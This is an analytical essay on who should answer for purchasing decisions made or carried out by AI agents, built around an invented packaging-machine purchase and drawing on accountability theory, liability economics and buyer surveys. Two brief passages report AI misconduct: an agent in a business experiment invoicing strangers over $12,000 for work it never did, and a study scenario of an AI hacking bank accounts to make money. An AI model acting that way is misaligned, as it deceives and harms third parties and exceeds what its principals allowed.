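# Human accountability in high-value decisions made or carried out with AI

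## What it means for someone to answer for a decision

Companies and consumers now let artificial intelligence (AI) systems recommend products, negotiate prices, place orders and make payments. When such a decision goes wrong, the people harmed usually want somebody to explain what happened and put it right. Human accountability means that an identifiable person has to give that explanation and may face consequences if it is inadequate. Many buyers, firms and regulators want such a person when the stakes are high. Others think that a company with assets, good records and insurance can answer for a decision just as well, whether a person or an AI system made it.

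Some of that disagreement is about words. "Responsible" has many senses in everyday English, and the legal philosopher John Gardner thinks that four or five of them matter (*Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, 2008). For buying and selling, the ideas to distinguish are accountability, liability, authority and plain causation. An invented purchase helps show how they differ.

### A packaging machine that falls short

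A food manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy a machine that packs its product into cartons. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions such as ordering, negotiating or paying, as well as producing text. The purchasing manager writes the agent a mandate, a recorded instruction stating what it may do for the company and within what limits. The seller also has an AI system, which handles enquiries and prepares quotations. In reply to an enquiry from the buyer's agent, the seller's system gives the machine's speed as 120 cartons a minute. The agent negotiates the price down to $200,000 and the sale goes through. Once installed, the machine packs 90 cartons a minute, which leaves the manufacturer 14,400 cartons short over an eight-hour shift.

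Nobody yet knows why. The figure may have been wrong from the start. It may be right for a smaller carton than the manufacturer uses, in which case someone on the buyer's side left out something important. Or the installers may have made a mistake. The example also leaves open whether anyone read the order before it went out.

The manufacturer is the principal, the company on whose behalf the buyer's agent acts. The seller is the counterparty, the other side of the transaction. Both companies are deployers, meaning they use an AI system in their own business. Each probably got its system from a provider, the company that builds or supplies it.

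### Accountability, liability, authority and cause

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a boss, a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The relationship counts as accountability if consequences are possible, even if none follow. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no formal power to punish but still gets people redress, and because a forum may well approve of what it hears.

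Transparency is not enough for accountability, because publishing information does not oblige anyone to face a particular questioner. The seller is transparent if it emails the manufacturer a log of the conversation between the two AI systems, but it is held accountable when its head of sales has to meet the manufacturer's plant manager, defend the figure of 120, take follow-up questions and risk losing the customer.

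In Bovens's definition, the actor can be an organisation or an individual, so the definition does not settle whether a human has to be involved. The narrower term "answerable person" means an identifiable human who must explain a decision, can be sanctioned for it, and is expected to be able to change it. The last condition goes beyond Bovens, who treats accountability as mostly about past conduct.

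Liability is a legal duty to bear a loss or a penalty. It can fall on a company as well as on a human, and on someone who did nothing wrong. This happened to postmasters who ran UK Post Office branches under contract. In about 1999, the Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon. Bugs in the software sometimes made it report shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office held postmasters liable for them. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that many thousands of people were wrongly held responsible for these illusory losses and that courts wrongly convicted many hundreds. About 10,000 people were eligible for the redress schemes when the report came out.

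The inquiry itself is an example of the opposite case, accountability without liability. Witnesses had to explain themselves in public, and the chair judged the behaviour of individuals, and of the Post Office and its supplier Fujitsu, wholly unacceptable. But section 2 of the *Inquiries Act 2005* bars an inquiry panel from ruling on anyone's civil or criminal liability. According to the government's explanatory notes to the Act, this is because inquiries exist to investigate facts and prevent a recurrence, and their findings have no legal effect.

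Authority is the power, granted by law or by an organisation, to commit someone to a decision. Gardner discusses an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which a police chief recites the words of a marriage ceremony as well as a justice of the peace could. Nobody ends up married, because the law gives the chief's words no such effect. Different people often have the knowledge and the authority for a decision. The manufacturer's plant engineer may understand the machine thoroughly but have no power to buy it. An AI agent can produce the words "we accept", but contract law determines whether they bind the manufacturer.

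Causing a result is also different from answering for it. If someone shoves you into a bystander and knocks them over, you helped cause the fall but have no reasons to offer for it. Gardner describes the basic kind of responsibility as the ability to give reasons for what one did. Software complicates this a little, because the seller's AI system may well produce a fluent justification if asked why it quoted 120. Even if the manufacturer accepts that as an explanation, the system has no job, money or reputation to lose, so Bovens's last condition is not met unless a person or a company takes responsibility for what the system did.

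### Where an AI system can act in a purchase

A purchase involves several steps, and an AI system can take part in each of them.

| Step | In the machine purchase | What an AI system can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | The manufacturer looks for suppliers | Gather offers and work out total prices |
| Recommendation | One model looks like the best fit | Rank the options, suggest substitutes |
| Negotiation | The two sides settle price and delivery | Bargain, apply discounts within set limits |
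| Commitment | The order goes in | Accept terms, place or change the order |
| Payment | The manufacturer pays $200,000 | Start the payment |
| Performance | The seller delivers and installs the machine | Book delivery, coordinate supplies |
| Remedy | The manufacturer asks for a repair or its money back | Take the complaint, arrange a return or refund |

Most of the right-hand column comes from *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators. The paper describes an imagined large retailer whose automated assistant does nearly all of this for shoppers, within preset spending limits, and passes some cases to staff. The transfer of a case from an AI system to a person is called a handover. Some of this already happens. The insurer Allianz, for instance, uses seven specialised agents to process a single claim for spoiled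 food. On the buyer's side, *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that, when asked for a better phone contract, chooses one, authorises the switch, cancels the old contract and arranges the cancellation fees.

The regulators worry about what they call action bundling, in which an agent compares products, accepts terms and pays almost at once, and the customer may never experience these as separate decisions. When people buy a machine themselves, they have a chance to object while waiting for the quotation, before someone signs the order, and again when the invoice arrives. If the manufacturer later asks who decided that 120 cartons a minute was a believable figure, it may find that nobody ever considered it.

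Human approval restores a gap by making the transaction wait until a person accepts or rejects it. The DRCF suggests, as one option, stopping the agent when it needs payment details. For the packaging machine, that could be too late, because the manufacturer might already have committed to buying it.

### How the human's part shrinks

The DRCF sorts AI systems into five levels of autonomy. A tool, the lowest level, does only what someone asks in the moment, such as summarising three data sheets for the purchasing manager. An assistant can plan a few steps and propose the next one, but the manager carries it out. An operator completes a bounded job once a person has authorised it, which roughly describes the buyer's agent in the example. A collaborator starts and coordinates work without constant prompting, but needs human approval for high-impact decisions. It might notice that the old machine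 is wearing out and bring the manager a negotiated contract to sign. An autonomous actor, the highest level, makes decisions and manages resources with little human help, perhaps with a budget limit and a shutdown switch.

Scales like this are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that the researchers Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. The DRCF cites a more recent scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names each level after the human's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. "Operator" means the human in this scale, although the regulators use it for the AI system.

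The human roles that Feng and colleagues describe give people different amounts of control over a decision. The consultant can still ask for changes to the plan. The approver comes in only when the agent gets stuck or needs a signature, and Feng and colleagues worry that this person will start approving things without looking. The observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. A company could still name the observer as the person who answers for a purchase, and discipline them afterwards, but the observer could not have got a better price or asked about carton sizes.

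In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant and operator levels and called the top two levels largely theoretical. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey from September, still describes fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation, though it relies on a 2025 source. Both describe how firms had set up their systems, and may soon be out of date. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since a developer can make a very capable agent check with its user before every action or let a weak one run unattended. If they are right, better models do not by themselves remove the human from a purchase; somebody has to decide to do that, and could be asked to justify it.

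### What makes a decision high-value

A high-value decision is one whose failure has serious consequences. This can be because the decision involves a lot of money, is hard to undo, depends on a need that is hard to put into words, or affects people outside the deal. The purchase of the packaging machine meets all four conditions. It involves $200,000, and it is hard to undo because the manufacturer has rearranged its production line around the machine. The description "packs cartons quickly" leaves out the size of the carton, the product inside it and the staff who will run the line. The purchase also affects a supermarket that is waiting for the food.

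A decision can be high-value even when no money changes hands. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who tells an AI assistant to circulate a legal brief for comments, without saying that it should stay within the in-house team. The assistant sends it outside the team, and nobody can unsend it.

People also disagree about the stakes because they count different losses. In *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, Doug Bonderud reports the consultant Guy Pearce's view that automated lending is fairly low-stakes, since the worst outcome is a default and some legal action, whereas a mistake in prioritizing hospital patients could kill someone. This view counts the lender's losses, but the DRCF mentions offers of credit among the automated decisions that can trigger data protection rules requiring meaningful human involvement, because of their effect on the applicant. A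 firm that sets its approval threshold based only on its own losses will miss cases where the harm falls on someone else.

### The slide from 1979

Writers on AI and accountability often quote a slide supposedly made at IBM in 1979. According to the slide, "a computer must never make a management decision" because it "can never be held accountable".

The origin of the slide is poorly documented. Simon Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces the image to a Twitter user who posted it in February 2017 and said it came from internal IBM training; Book and Sword's *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (2023) gives the date as 17 February. According to the same user, a flood destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times at the request of Jonty Wareing, who was looking for the source, but could not find the slide.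 The failed search proves little, because branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived.

The slide's date and attribution rest on one person's account, and later repetitions add no evidence. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) dates the slide to 1979 as fact but cites only a tweet, and Bonderud credits an "IBM Training Manual" without saying where to find a copy. IBM's interest in the general theme is easier to establish. Peter Morris (2025), in *Motto Origin*, found the slogan "Machines should work. People should think" in an IBM advertisement that appears to date from 1967.

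The argument's conclusion follows only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. But in companies, a manager or the firm often answers for a junior employee's decision, and a firm could answer for its software's decisions in the same way.

Andy Masley's *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* also disputes the first line, arguing that we hold computers to higher standards than people, can monitor them more closely, and can correct them far more invasively. Computers escape social punishment, but Masley considers that only a means to an end. His argument seems right about what is technically possible, but it assumes that the system's owner wants to find the faults. Postmasters began complaining about Horizon almost as soon as it arrived, and for years the Post Office insisted that Horizon's data was accurate. The software could have been corrected all along, but nobody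 with the power to correct it had to take the complaints seriously.

### Who might have to answer for the machine

The manufacturer, 14,400 cartons short after every shift, has a long list of candidates.

- On its own side, there is the purchasing manager who wrote the mandate, the plant engineer who supplied (or forgot) the carton size, anyone who approved the order, and the executive who decided to let an agent negotiate in the first place.
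- At the seller, there is the head of sales, the engineer who measured the machine's speed, the employee who loaded the product data into the quotation system, and whoever installed the machine.
- Further away are the providers of the two AI systems, the developers of the underlying models, the payment firm and any insurers.
- The manufacturer and the seller are themselves candidates, as companies.

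The DRCF calls this the "many hands problem", in which accountability fragments across the businesses that build the models, turn them into products and put them to use. Pearce says in Bonderud's article that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". The regulators insist that an organisation keeps its legal duties even when an agent acts autonomously. But those duties fall on companies, and the manufacturer still does not know which person to call.

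The people on the list also differ in what they know and what they have the authority to do. The engineer who measured the speed could probably explain the figure of 120 but cannot authorise a refund, while the head of sales can authorise one but may not know where the figure came from. The head of sales is probably the closest the seller has to an answerable person, provided that the seller lets its staff see what its AI system promised and gives them the authority to repair the machine, take it back or cut the price.

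## Why a buyer or a firm would want a person to answer

The manufacturer whose packaging machine runs at 90 cartons a minute would probably like a named contact at the seller, preferably someone it talked to before the sale. It might want this for at least five reasons. A person with a lot to lose may be more careful. A person who vouches for a machine may know something that the buyer does not. People can make exceptions that the contract doesn't provide for. After a failure, people want an explanation and often someone to blame. And the purchasing manager, who answers to a boss, would like someone else to be on record as responsible.

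These reasons rest on different assumptions, and a company with enough money and good records can satisfy some of them without naming anyone.

### Someone with a lot to lose takes more care

Suppose the seller could have tested the machine with the manufacturer's own cartons before the sale for $500. The test would reduce the chance of a failed purchase, which would cause a $200,000 loss, from 2% to 1%. The average loss would fall from $4,000 to $2,000, so spending $500 would save $2,000, and somebody ought to run the test.

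Whether anybody runs the test depends on how much the decision-maker stands to lose. The test lowers the risk by one percentage point, so its value to the decision-maker is 1% of what they have at stake.

| Who decides | At stake | Average saving from the check | Worth $500? | Worth $5? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seller liable for the whole loss | $200,000 | $2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Seller whose liability stops at $30,000 | $30,000 | $300 | No | Yes |
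| Employee who would lose $60,000 of future pay | $60,000 | $600 | Yes | Yes |

The check costs $500 and is worthwhile for anyone with more than $50,000 at stake. The seller with limited liability skips it, but an employee who fears for their career will carry it out. The simplest argument for personal sanctions is that a named person may have enough at stake when the company has too little.

If an AI system can do the same check for $5, perhaps by comparing the carton drawings with the machine's test results, the dividing line drops from $50,000 to $500. The seller with limited liability now makes the check too, without anyone having to threaten an employee.

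The threat to the employee also has to be realistic. An employee who expects to escape blame half the time has only $30,000 at stake on average, the same as the seller that skips the test. The $500 test is worthwhile to the employee only if they expect to lose the $60,000 in at least five out of six failures. That seems unlikely when, as with the packaging machine, half a dozen other people could have caused the problem.

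Sanctions can also make employees too cautious. The example assumes that the $500 for the test comes out of the employee's own time or budget. If the employer pays, an employee who fears the sanction has a reason to order the test at almost any price, even $5,000, although it saves only $2,000.

### Sellers that cannot pay for the damage

The seller with $30,000 at stake is a version of a well-known problem in the economics of law. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and firms that cause more damage than they can pay for. A defendant with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because $30,000 is the most it can lose. It therefore takes too little care and takes on activities it should avoid. For example, an electricity company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

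A limit on liability in a contract has the same effect on care, even if the seller is rich. The main difference is that the buyer agreed to the limit and may have got a lower price for it.

Firms with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance. If the defendant with $30,000 insures against the full $100,000, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victim. In Shavell's model, such a firm buys no insurance if it is indifferent to risk. The law can make insurance compulsory, which works well if insurers can see how careful each customer is and set premiums accordingly. If they cannot, compulsory insurance can make firms less careful, because a fully insured firm loses nothing by being careless.

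Shavell also finds that the problem is milder when a defendant pays only if it was negligent. Suppose the seller of the packaging machine, with $30,000 at stake, owes nothing if it ran the test. Skipping the test now costs it 2% of $30,000, or $600 on average, while running the test costs $500 and removes the liability, so it runs the test. This works only if somebody can establish afterwards whether the test took place, which is a good reason to keep records but does not require a named person.

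Polinsky and Shavell (1993) argue in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* that even a company that can pay in full may be unable to pass enough of the pressure of liability on to its staff. In their example, an accident would do $500,000 of harm. It has a 4% chance of happening if an employee is careless and a 1% chance if the employee takes care, which requires effort equivalent to $2,000. That effort is clearly worthwhile because it reduces the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000.

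The company has to pay for any harm, so it wants careful employees. But the most it can do to punish an employee is withhold a wage of about $32,000. Taking care reduces the chance of losing that wage by three percentage points, which is worth only about $970 to the employee, too little to make care worthwhile. If the state can add a fine of $100,000, the employee has enough reason to take care. The company has to raise wages to make up for the risk of a fine, but its total cost per employee still falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because it pays for fewer accidents.

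In economic terms, this is probably the best case for having a person answer alongside a solvent company. But it assumes that a company cannot observe how careful its employees are. With an AI system, the seller can read the log to see whether the system compared the carton sizes, and can require the comparison on every quotation, so nobody has to be motivated to make that check. Somebody still chose the system and decided which checks it should run, and their diligence is as hard to observe as anyone else's.

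### A signature can carry information

The seller's engineer may know how the machine behaves with unusual cartons, while the manufacturer has only a data sheet. If the engineer is willing to vouch for the machine, the manufacturer can learn something from that.

Suppose an engineer gets a $2,000 bonus if the sale goes through but would lose $60,000 of future pay if the machine fails after the engineer has personally vouched for it. An engineer who has tried the cartons and puts the risk of failure at 1% expects to lose $600 by giving the assurance, and gives it. One who has doubts and puts the risk at 10% expects to lose $6,000, and declines. Economists call such an assurance a costly signal. It is informative because its expected cost is higher for an engineer who thinks the machine is more likely to fail.

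An engineer's assurance helps the buyer only if the engineer has looked at that particular order and will suffer if the assurance turns out to be wrong. The buyer learns very little from the signature of somebody who approves 300 quotations a day.

A money-back guarantee can send a similar signal without involving any individual. If the seller makes $10,000 on the machine and promises to refund the $200,000 price if it fails, the promise costs $2,000 on average at a 1% risk of failure and $20,000 at a 10% risk, so the seller would offer it only on a machine it trusted. The guarantee also gives the buyer its money back, whereas ruining an engineer's career does not compensate the buyer.

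I find the guarantee the better signal in most cases, but it has a weakness.

A company that sells thousands of machines may offer the same guarantee on all of them, based on their average failure rate. A manufacturer can't learn from that offer how well the machine will handle its particular cartons. An engineer who has tested the machine with those cartons knows more than the average. The seller could provide most of that missing information by pricing the guarantee separately for each order, since an unusually high price would warn the buyer.

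### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

If the contract promises 120 cartons a minute without giving a carton size, and the machine reaches 120 with small cartons, then on a literal reading the seller has kept its promise. A head of sales who wants to keep the customer might still supply a bigger feeder at cost, or lend a second machine until the supermarket has its food. A system that only compares the complaint with the specification will reject the claim.

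Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not settle what should happen in some situation. Practically all contracts are incomplete, because planning for every situation would cost too much. The case for having a person answer is that somebody has to recognise when the written rule would lead to a silly result, and have the authority to do something else.

Buyers leave a lot unsaid even for ordinary products. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes a test in which the payments company Visa had 22 AI agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Another AI agent acted as the customer. It had a list of needs, such as a television that worked with a child's games console and came with a 30-day return window, but it volunteered only some of them. The shopping agents had to ask the right questions to find out the rest. They succeeded only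 about 57% of the time overall, although the best two managed 82%.

An obvious objection is that the manufacturer needs discretion here, and a human may not have it. Many call-centre workers must follow a script and cannot authorise a refund. A seller could also give its AI system discretion, with a budget of, say, $5,000 per customer for repairs and goodwill payments. Human discretion also tends to favour customers who complain loudly or know somebody at the company.

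Still, a budget only covers remedies that someone thought of in advance. Lending the manufacturer a second machine might be cheap for the seller this week, because one is idle in a warehouse, and very expensive next week. A system with the necessary information and authority could decide whether to lend it, but a seller may hesitate to give open-ended authority to software that a clever customer could talk into giving things away.

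### Wanting an explanation, and someone to blame

Some of the reasons people want someone to answer for a failure have little to do with preventing the next one. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn would leave nobody to hold responsible for some harms.

Matthias starts from the idea that you can fairly hold people responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. The maker of an ordinary product passes control to the user through instructions that describe what the product will do. You are then at fault if you burn your house down with a candle, unless the candle exploded, which would be the maker's fault. This doesn't work for a machine that changes its own behaviour in use, because neither the maker nor the user can predict what it will do.

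Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The maker can say that the lift had adjusted its own program since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly blamed, and that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of what they do.

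This seems too hasty a conclusion for commercial purchases. A seller may be unable to predict which quotations its AI system will get wrong, but it can estimate how many, and it decides whether the system may send quotations unchecked. Matthias concedes something similar in a footnote, which says that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. People can therefore answer for putting a system to use even when they could not have foreseen a particular mistake.

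Matthias considers whether an expert could close the gap by approving everything a lung cancer diagnosis system does. He objects that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. That is a fair point about remote clinics with no pathologist, but a manufacturer can ask an engineer to check the $200,000 purchases and not the $200 ones.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher separates the question of who pays from the question of who deserves punishment. Strict liability, which makes someone pay whether or not they were at fault, can compensate the victim, and so can a public insurance fund, but neither identifies a wrongdoer. Danaher thinks that people have a strong urge to find one, that robots will cause more harm as they do more things, and that often neither the robot nor its makers will deserve the blame. He calls the mismatch between this urge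 and the lack of anyone who deserves blame a retribution gap.

Compensation from a company may not satisfy the urge to see a person punished. Danaher points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers punished and didn't think fines on the banks were enough. One proposed solution is for senior managers to accept responsibility in advance for whatever their company's robots do, much as military commanders do for their troops.

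Danaher reserves retributive blame for people who intended harm, or were reckless or grossly negligent. An employee who typed the wrong speed for a packaging machine into a database was probably just careless, so the manufacturer would have nobody to punish in Danaher's sense, even if no AI system had been involved. By the same standard, someone who committed fraud could be blamed, as could a manager who knew that the system invented figures and left it running.

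Kraaijeveld (2019) raises a more basic objection in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*. He accepts that people want retribution but denies that wanting it justifies it. On the account he adopts, anger at wrongdoers evolved because punishing them had useful effects, such as deterrence. The feeling is therefore poor evidence that punishment is right when it has no useful effects. Kraaijeveld thinks people should learn to control the urge, as they should control an unconscious prejudice.

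He may well be right about the ethics, but companies have to deal with how customers actually assign blame, and experiments suggest that blame can shift awkwardly between an AI system and its user. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after its user told it to make money. On a blame scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the system an average of 78 and the user 45. When the user had told the system to do the hacking, the averages were 47 for the system and 87 for the user.

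Many people are willing to blame software, but that does not help much if the software cannot pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines where the blame goes next. In the study, 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice or a loss of data. About 36% gave some of the fault to the AI system. The researchers then told the jurors that the system was not a legal person and could not be at fault. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the system, depending on how one counts, they shifted some of that blame to the victim or the person using the AI.

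These were accidents, and a dispute between two companies may go differently. But the manufacturer is both the victim and the user of an AI agent, so it is in a bad position if blame shifts to victims or users. That gives it a practical reason to settle before the purchase who will answer for the seller's figures. A company can answer for them as well as a person can.

Without a named person, it is easier to satisfy a wish for an explanation than a wish for blame. If the log shows that the figure of 120 came from a test with small cartons, the manufacturer knows what happened, but it may still want someone at the seller to admit it.

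### Cover for the employee who buys

The purchasing manager is spending the manufacturer's money but has their own career to protect. If the machine fails, their boss will ask why they bought it. "Their chief engineer assured me it would work" is a better answer than "their chatbot said so", even if the chatbot is usually right.

This can lead to bad purchases. Suppose the manager has to choose between two suppliers.

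- An automated supplier charges $200,000, and its machines fail 1% of the time.
- A supplier with a reassuring chief engineer charges $206,000, and its machines fail 2% of the time.

If a failure costs $200,000, the automated supplier costs the manufacturer $202,000 on average, and the supplier whose chief engineer gives an assurance costs $210,000. But suppose the manager would certainly lose $60,000 of future pay if the automated supplier failed, and would have only a one-in-four chance of losing it if the other supplier failed. The manager's expected loss is then $600 with the automated supplier and $300 with the other, so the manager picks the other supplier even though it costs the company $8,000 more on average.

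In this example, having a named person helps the manager but harms the company. The company could fix the problem by judging its buyers on whether they chose sensibly given the information they had, rather than on how the purchase turned out. That policy is easy to write but hard to follow when a production line has stopped. Until employers do this, a seller that refuses to name anyone may lose sales to worse competitors.

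### The case for a company without a named person

Most people are happy to take money from a cash machine without knowing who programmed it. If the machine debits $100 but hands over only $80, the customer complains to the bank. The bank can compare the cash left in the machine with its records and correct the account. The customer does not need to meet an engineer or see anyone disciplined.

A supporter of company liability would say that this arrangement is better than having a named person answer, and that much more of commerce should work this way. A company can usually pay far more than an employee, since someone with $60,000 cannot cover a $200,000 loss. The company also remains after the employee who gave the assurance has left. When it finds a fault in its AI system, it can correct it for every customer at once, whereas disciplining one salesperson may only teach the others to keep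 quiet. It also has less need for a scapegoat if it expects a certain number of failures and has set aside money for them.

People are also expensive. Suppose a shop's AI system handles $200 orders and gets 1% of them wrong. Full refunds cost the shop an average of $2 an order. If a person reviewed every order and halved the errors, the shop would save $1 an order in refunds but spend $5 on the review. Customers would end up paying the extra $4.

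Economic theory gives this view some support. One of Shavell's remedies for defendants who cannot pay is to extend liability to someone who has assets and can control the defendant, such as an employer. Pommey (2026) models a firm in which a principal hires an agent to prevent accidents and the agent may be too poor to pay a fine. In that case it matters who is fined, and in some circumstances the best policy is to fine only the principal.

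AI may also make insurance work better. Shavell worried that insurers often cannot see how careful their customers are. An insurer could test a seller's AI system on a thousand past enquiries and charge more if it invents figures, a test it would be unusual to give a human sales team.

The cash machine has some advantages over the packaging machine, though. The loss is a sum of money, so a refund puts it right. The bank can find out what happened by counting the cash, and there are enough withdrawals to measure an error rate. The manufacturer made only one purchase, the two sides may disagree about what 120 meant, and a refund will not get food to the supermarket by Friday. The seller could help by agreeing in advance on a test and on compensation for lost production. But the less a purchase resembles a cash withdrawal, the more the two sides can dispute, and the more useful it is to have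 a person with the authority to settle the dispute.

The company also has to be solvent, and AI makes it cheap to start insolvent ones. In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had AI models run real businesses, including one that sold funeral programmes and lost $503. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each of the 15 businesses had its own bank account and $1,000 of starting capital. A firm of that size with nobody behind it could refund a few customers but could not pay for a failed packaging machine, however good its records were.

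### If the AI system makes fewer mistakes than people

The case for a named person would look weaker if AI systems were better than people at buying and selling, and in some parts of the job they may be. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate with suppliers and close deals while companies decide how much authority to give them.

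Tests in late 2026 had mixed results on more open-ended work. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where models run a simulated vending machine business for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500. All 15 of the real businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales, although 77 hours is a short time to build a business and many human founders would have lost money too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

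Some failures went beyond incompetence. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven AI agents each received $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The researchers cancelled the invoices immediately.

None of this shows how often a human buyer would have made a mistake on the same purchase. Roberts's article, for example, gives no success rate for human shop assistants, who also sometimes sell people the wrong television. The models are also improving quickly. This raises the question of how far the five reasons would still apply if AI systems made fewer mistakes.

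If AI became more reliable, the argument from sanctions would change the most. Suppose the risk of a failed purchase falls from 2% to 0.2%, and a check halves the remaining risk. For a seller liable for the full $200,000, a check then saves $200 on average, so a $500 human check is not worth buying but a $5 automated check is. The automated check is also worthwhile for a seller with $30,000 at stake, because it saves $30. But a firm with only $1,000 to lose saves $1, so it skips even the $5 check. Better AI therefore removes much of the reason to threaten employees, but the problem of firms with too little to lose remains.

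An engineer's assurance would keep its value only where the engineer knows something about the order that the seller's system does not. This may not happen often if the system has the carton drawings and the test results. The need for exceptions would last longer, because a low error rate on ordinary orders is little evidence of how the system will handle an unusual case that the contract doesn't cover. Whether a person has to make the exception depends on how much discretion companies are willing to give their software.

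Blame is harder to predict. Customers may come to accept a rare AI failure as they would a power cut, or they may be angrier because they had stopped expecting one. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's study blamed the system heavily when it had chosen the harmful method itself. This suggests that people will blame more capable agents more, even though those agents will be no better able to pay compensation.

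For a purchasing manager who wants to avoid blame, trusting an AI agent is now the risky choice, but that could reverse. Once most companies buy through AI agents with a good record, a manager who overrules one and gets it wrong will have to explain the decision.

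## What surveys and experiments show about buyers

Listing reasons to want an accountable person is easier than finding out how many buyers want one. Surveys mostly measure whether buyers would rather deal with a person or with software, and experiments mostly measure whether they buy, so neither quite measures whether buyers want a person to be accountable.

### Business buyers and sales representatives

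The most quoted figures come from Gartner, a research firm that sells advice to heads of sales, among others. In August and September 2024, Gartner (2025) surveyed 632 business buyers, and 61% preferred an overall buying experience without sales representatives. A year later, Gartner (2026) found the same preference among 67% of 646 buyers. With random samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points, so the preference probably became a little more common.

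But in what appears to be the same 2025 survey, Gartner (2026) found that 69% of buyers preferred to check AI-generated findings with a sales representative. This 69% and the 67% who wanted to buy without sales representatives add up to 136%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 36% of buyers gave both answers.

These answers can be consistent, because one question is about the purchase as a whole and the other is about a single task. The 2024 survey also asked about individual tasks, and on average buyers wanted to do 1.8 of them with online tools alone, 2.3 with a representative and 3.0 with both. They therefore wanted a representative for about three quarters of the tasks, even though 61% preferred to buy without one overall. They liked online tools for general information, and representatives for working out whether a product suited their company. Some were probably also tired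 of unwanted messages, since 73% avoided suppliers that sent irrelevant ones. The purchasing manager in the packaging machine example could compare a dozen machines online, delete the sales emails, and then phone an engineer about carton sizes.

A buyer can want to check something with a representative without wanting the representative to answer for it. Among the buyers Gartner surveyed, 51% thought generative AI was more likely to mislead them, and 49% thought sales representatives were. A second opinion can be useful even if it is no more reliable than the first. If an AI system and a representative are each wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong only 1% of the time. The check is much less useful if both rely on the same faulty data sheet.

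Other results from Gartner suggest that buyers value being understood. Nolan (2026) reports in *69% of Buyers Rely on Reps to Validate AI* that buyers were 39 percentage points more likely to say that a representative understood their needs than that generative AI did, and 32 points more likely to say that a representative made them confident in the purchase. In a survey of 725 buyers in late 2021, Gartner (2022) found that 83% preferred to order or pay digitally, but that people who bought this way were significantly more likely to regret the purchase. None of these published results covers whether buyers wanted someone who could be sanctioned, or who had the authority to fix a failure.

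### Gartner's forecast for 2030

In August 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2030, 75% of business buyers would prefer sales experiences that prioritise human interaction over AI. The announcement gives no sample or method for this forecast. By October, destinationCRM had reported it under the headline *Buyers Are Pushing Back Against AI* (2025), as if the change had already happened.

Gartner's main argument was that it had begun to see a reversal in the growing demand for buying without representatives, but the survey it started that same month found more of this demand than the year before. The forecast may still come true, because buyers could tire of AI as it spreads, and a sale can "prioritize" human interaction while software handles most of the sale. But I would give the forecast little weight, partly because Gartner's customers include people who run sales teams and have an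 obvious interest in hearing that salespeople will still matter.

### Letting an AI agent do the buying

Consumers seem happy to let AI help them shop but reluctant to let it buy things for them. In January 2026, Gartner (2026) asked 322 US consumers whether they would let AI make purchase decisions. Even for lower-stakes categories such as household supplies, no more than 11% said yes.

Chain Store Age reports a higher figure from a survey by the consulting firm Accenture, in which 32% of more than 25,000 consumers in 16 countries would let an agent make the final choice. These consumers would be giving up less control, because the agent would choose within limits on price and preferences and they would still make the payment themselves. Most people seem unwilling to let an agent pay. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* found that the few who would accept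 automatic payments wanted them mainly for routine or cheap purchases.

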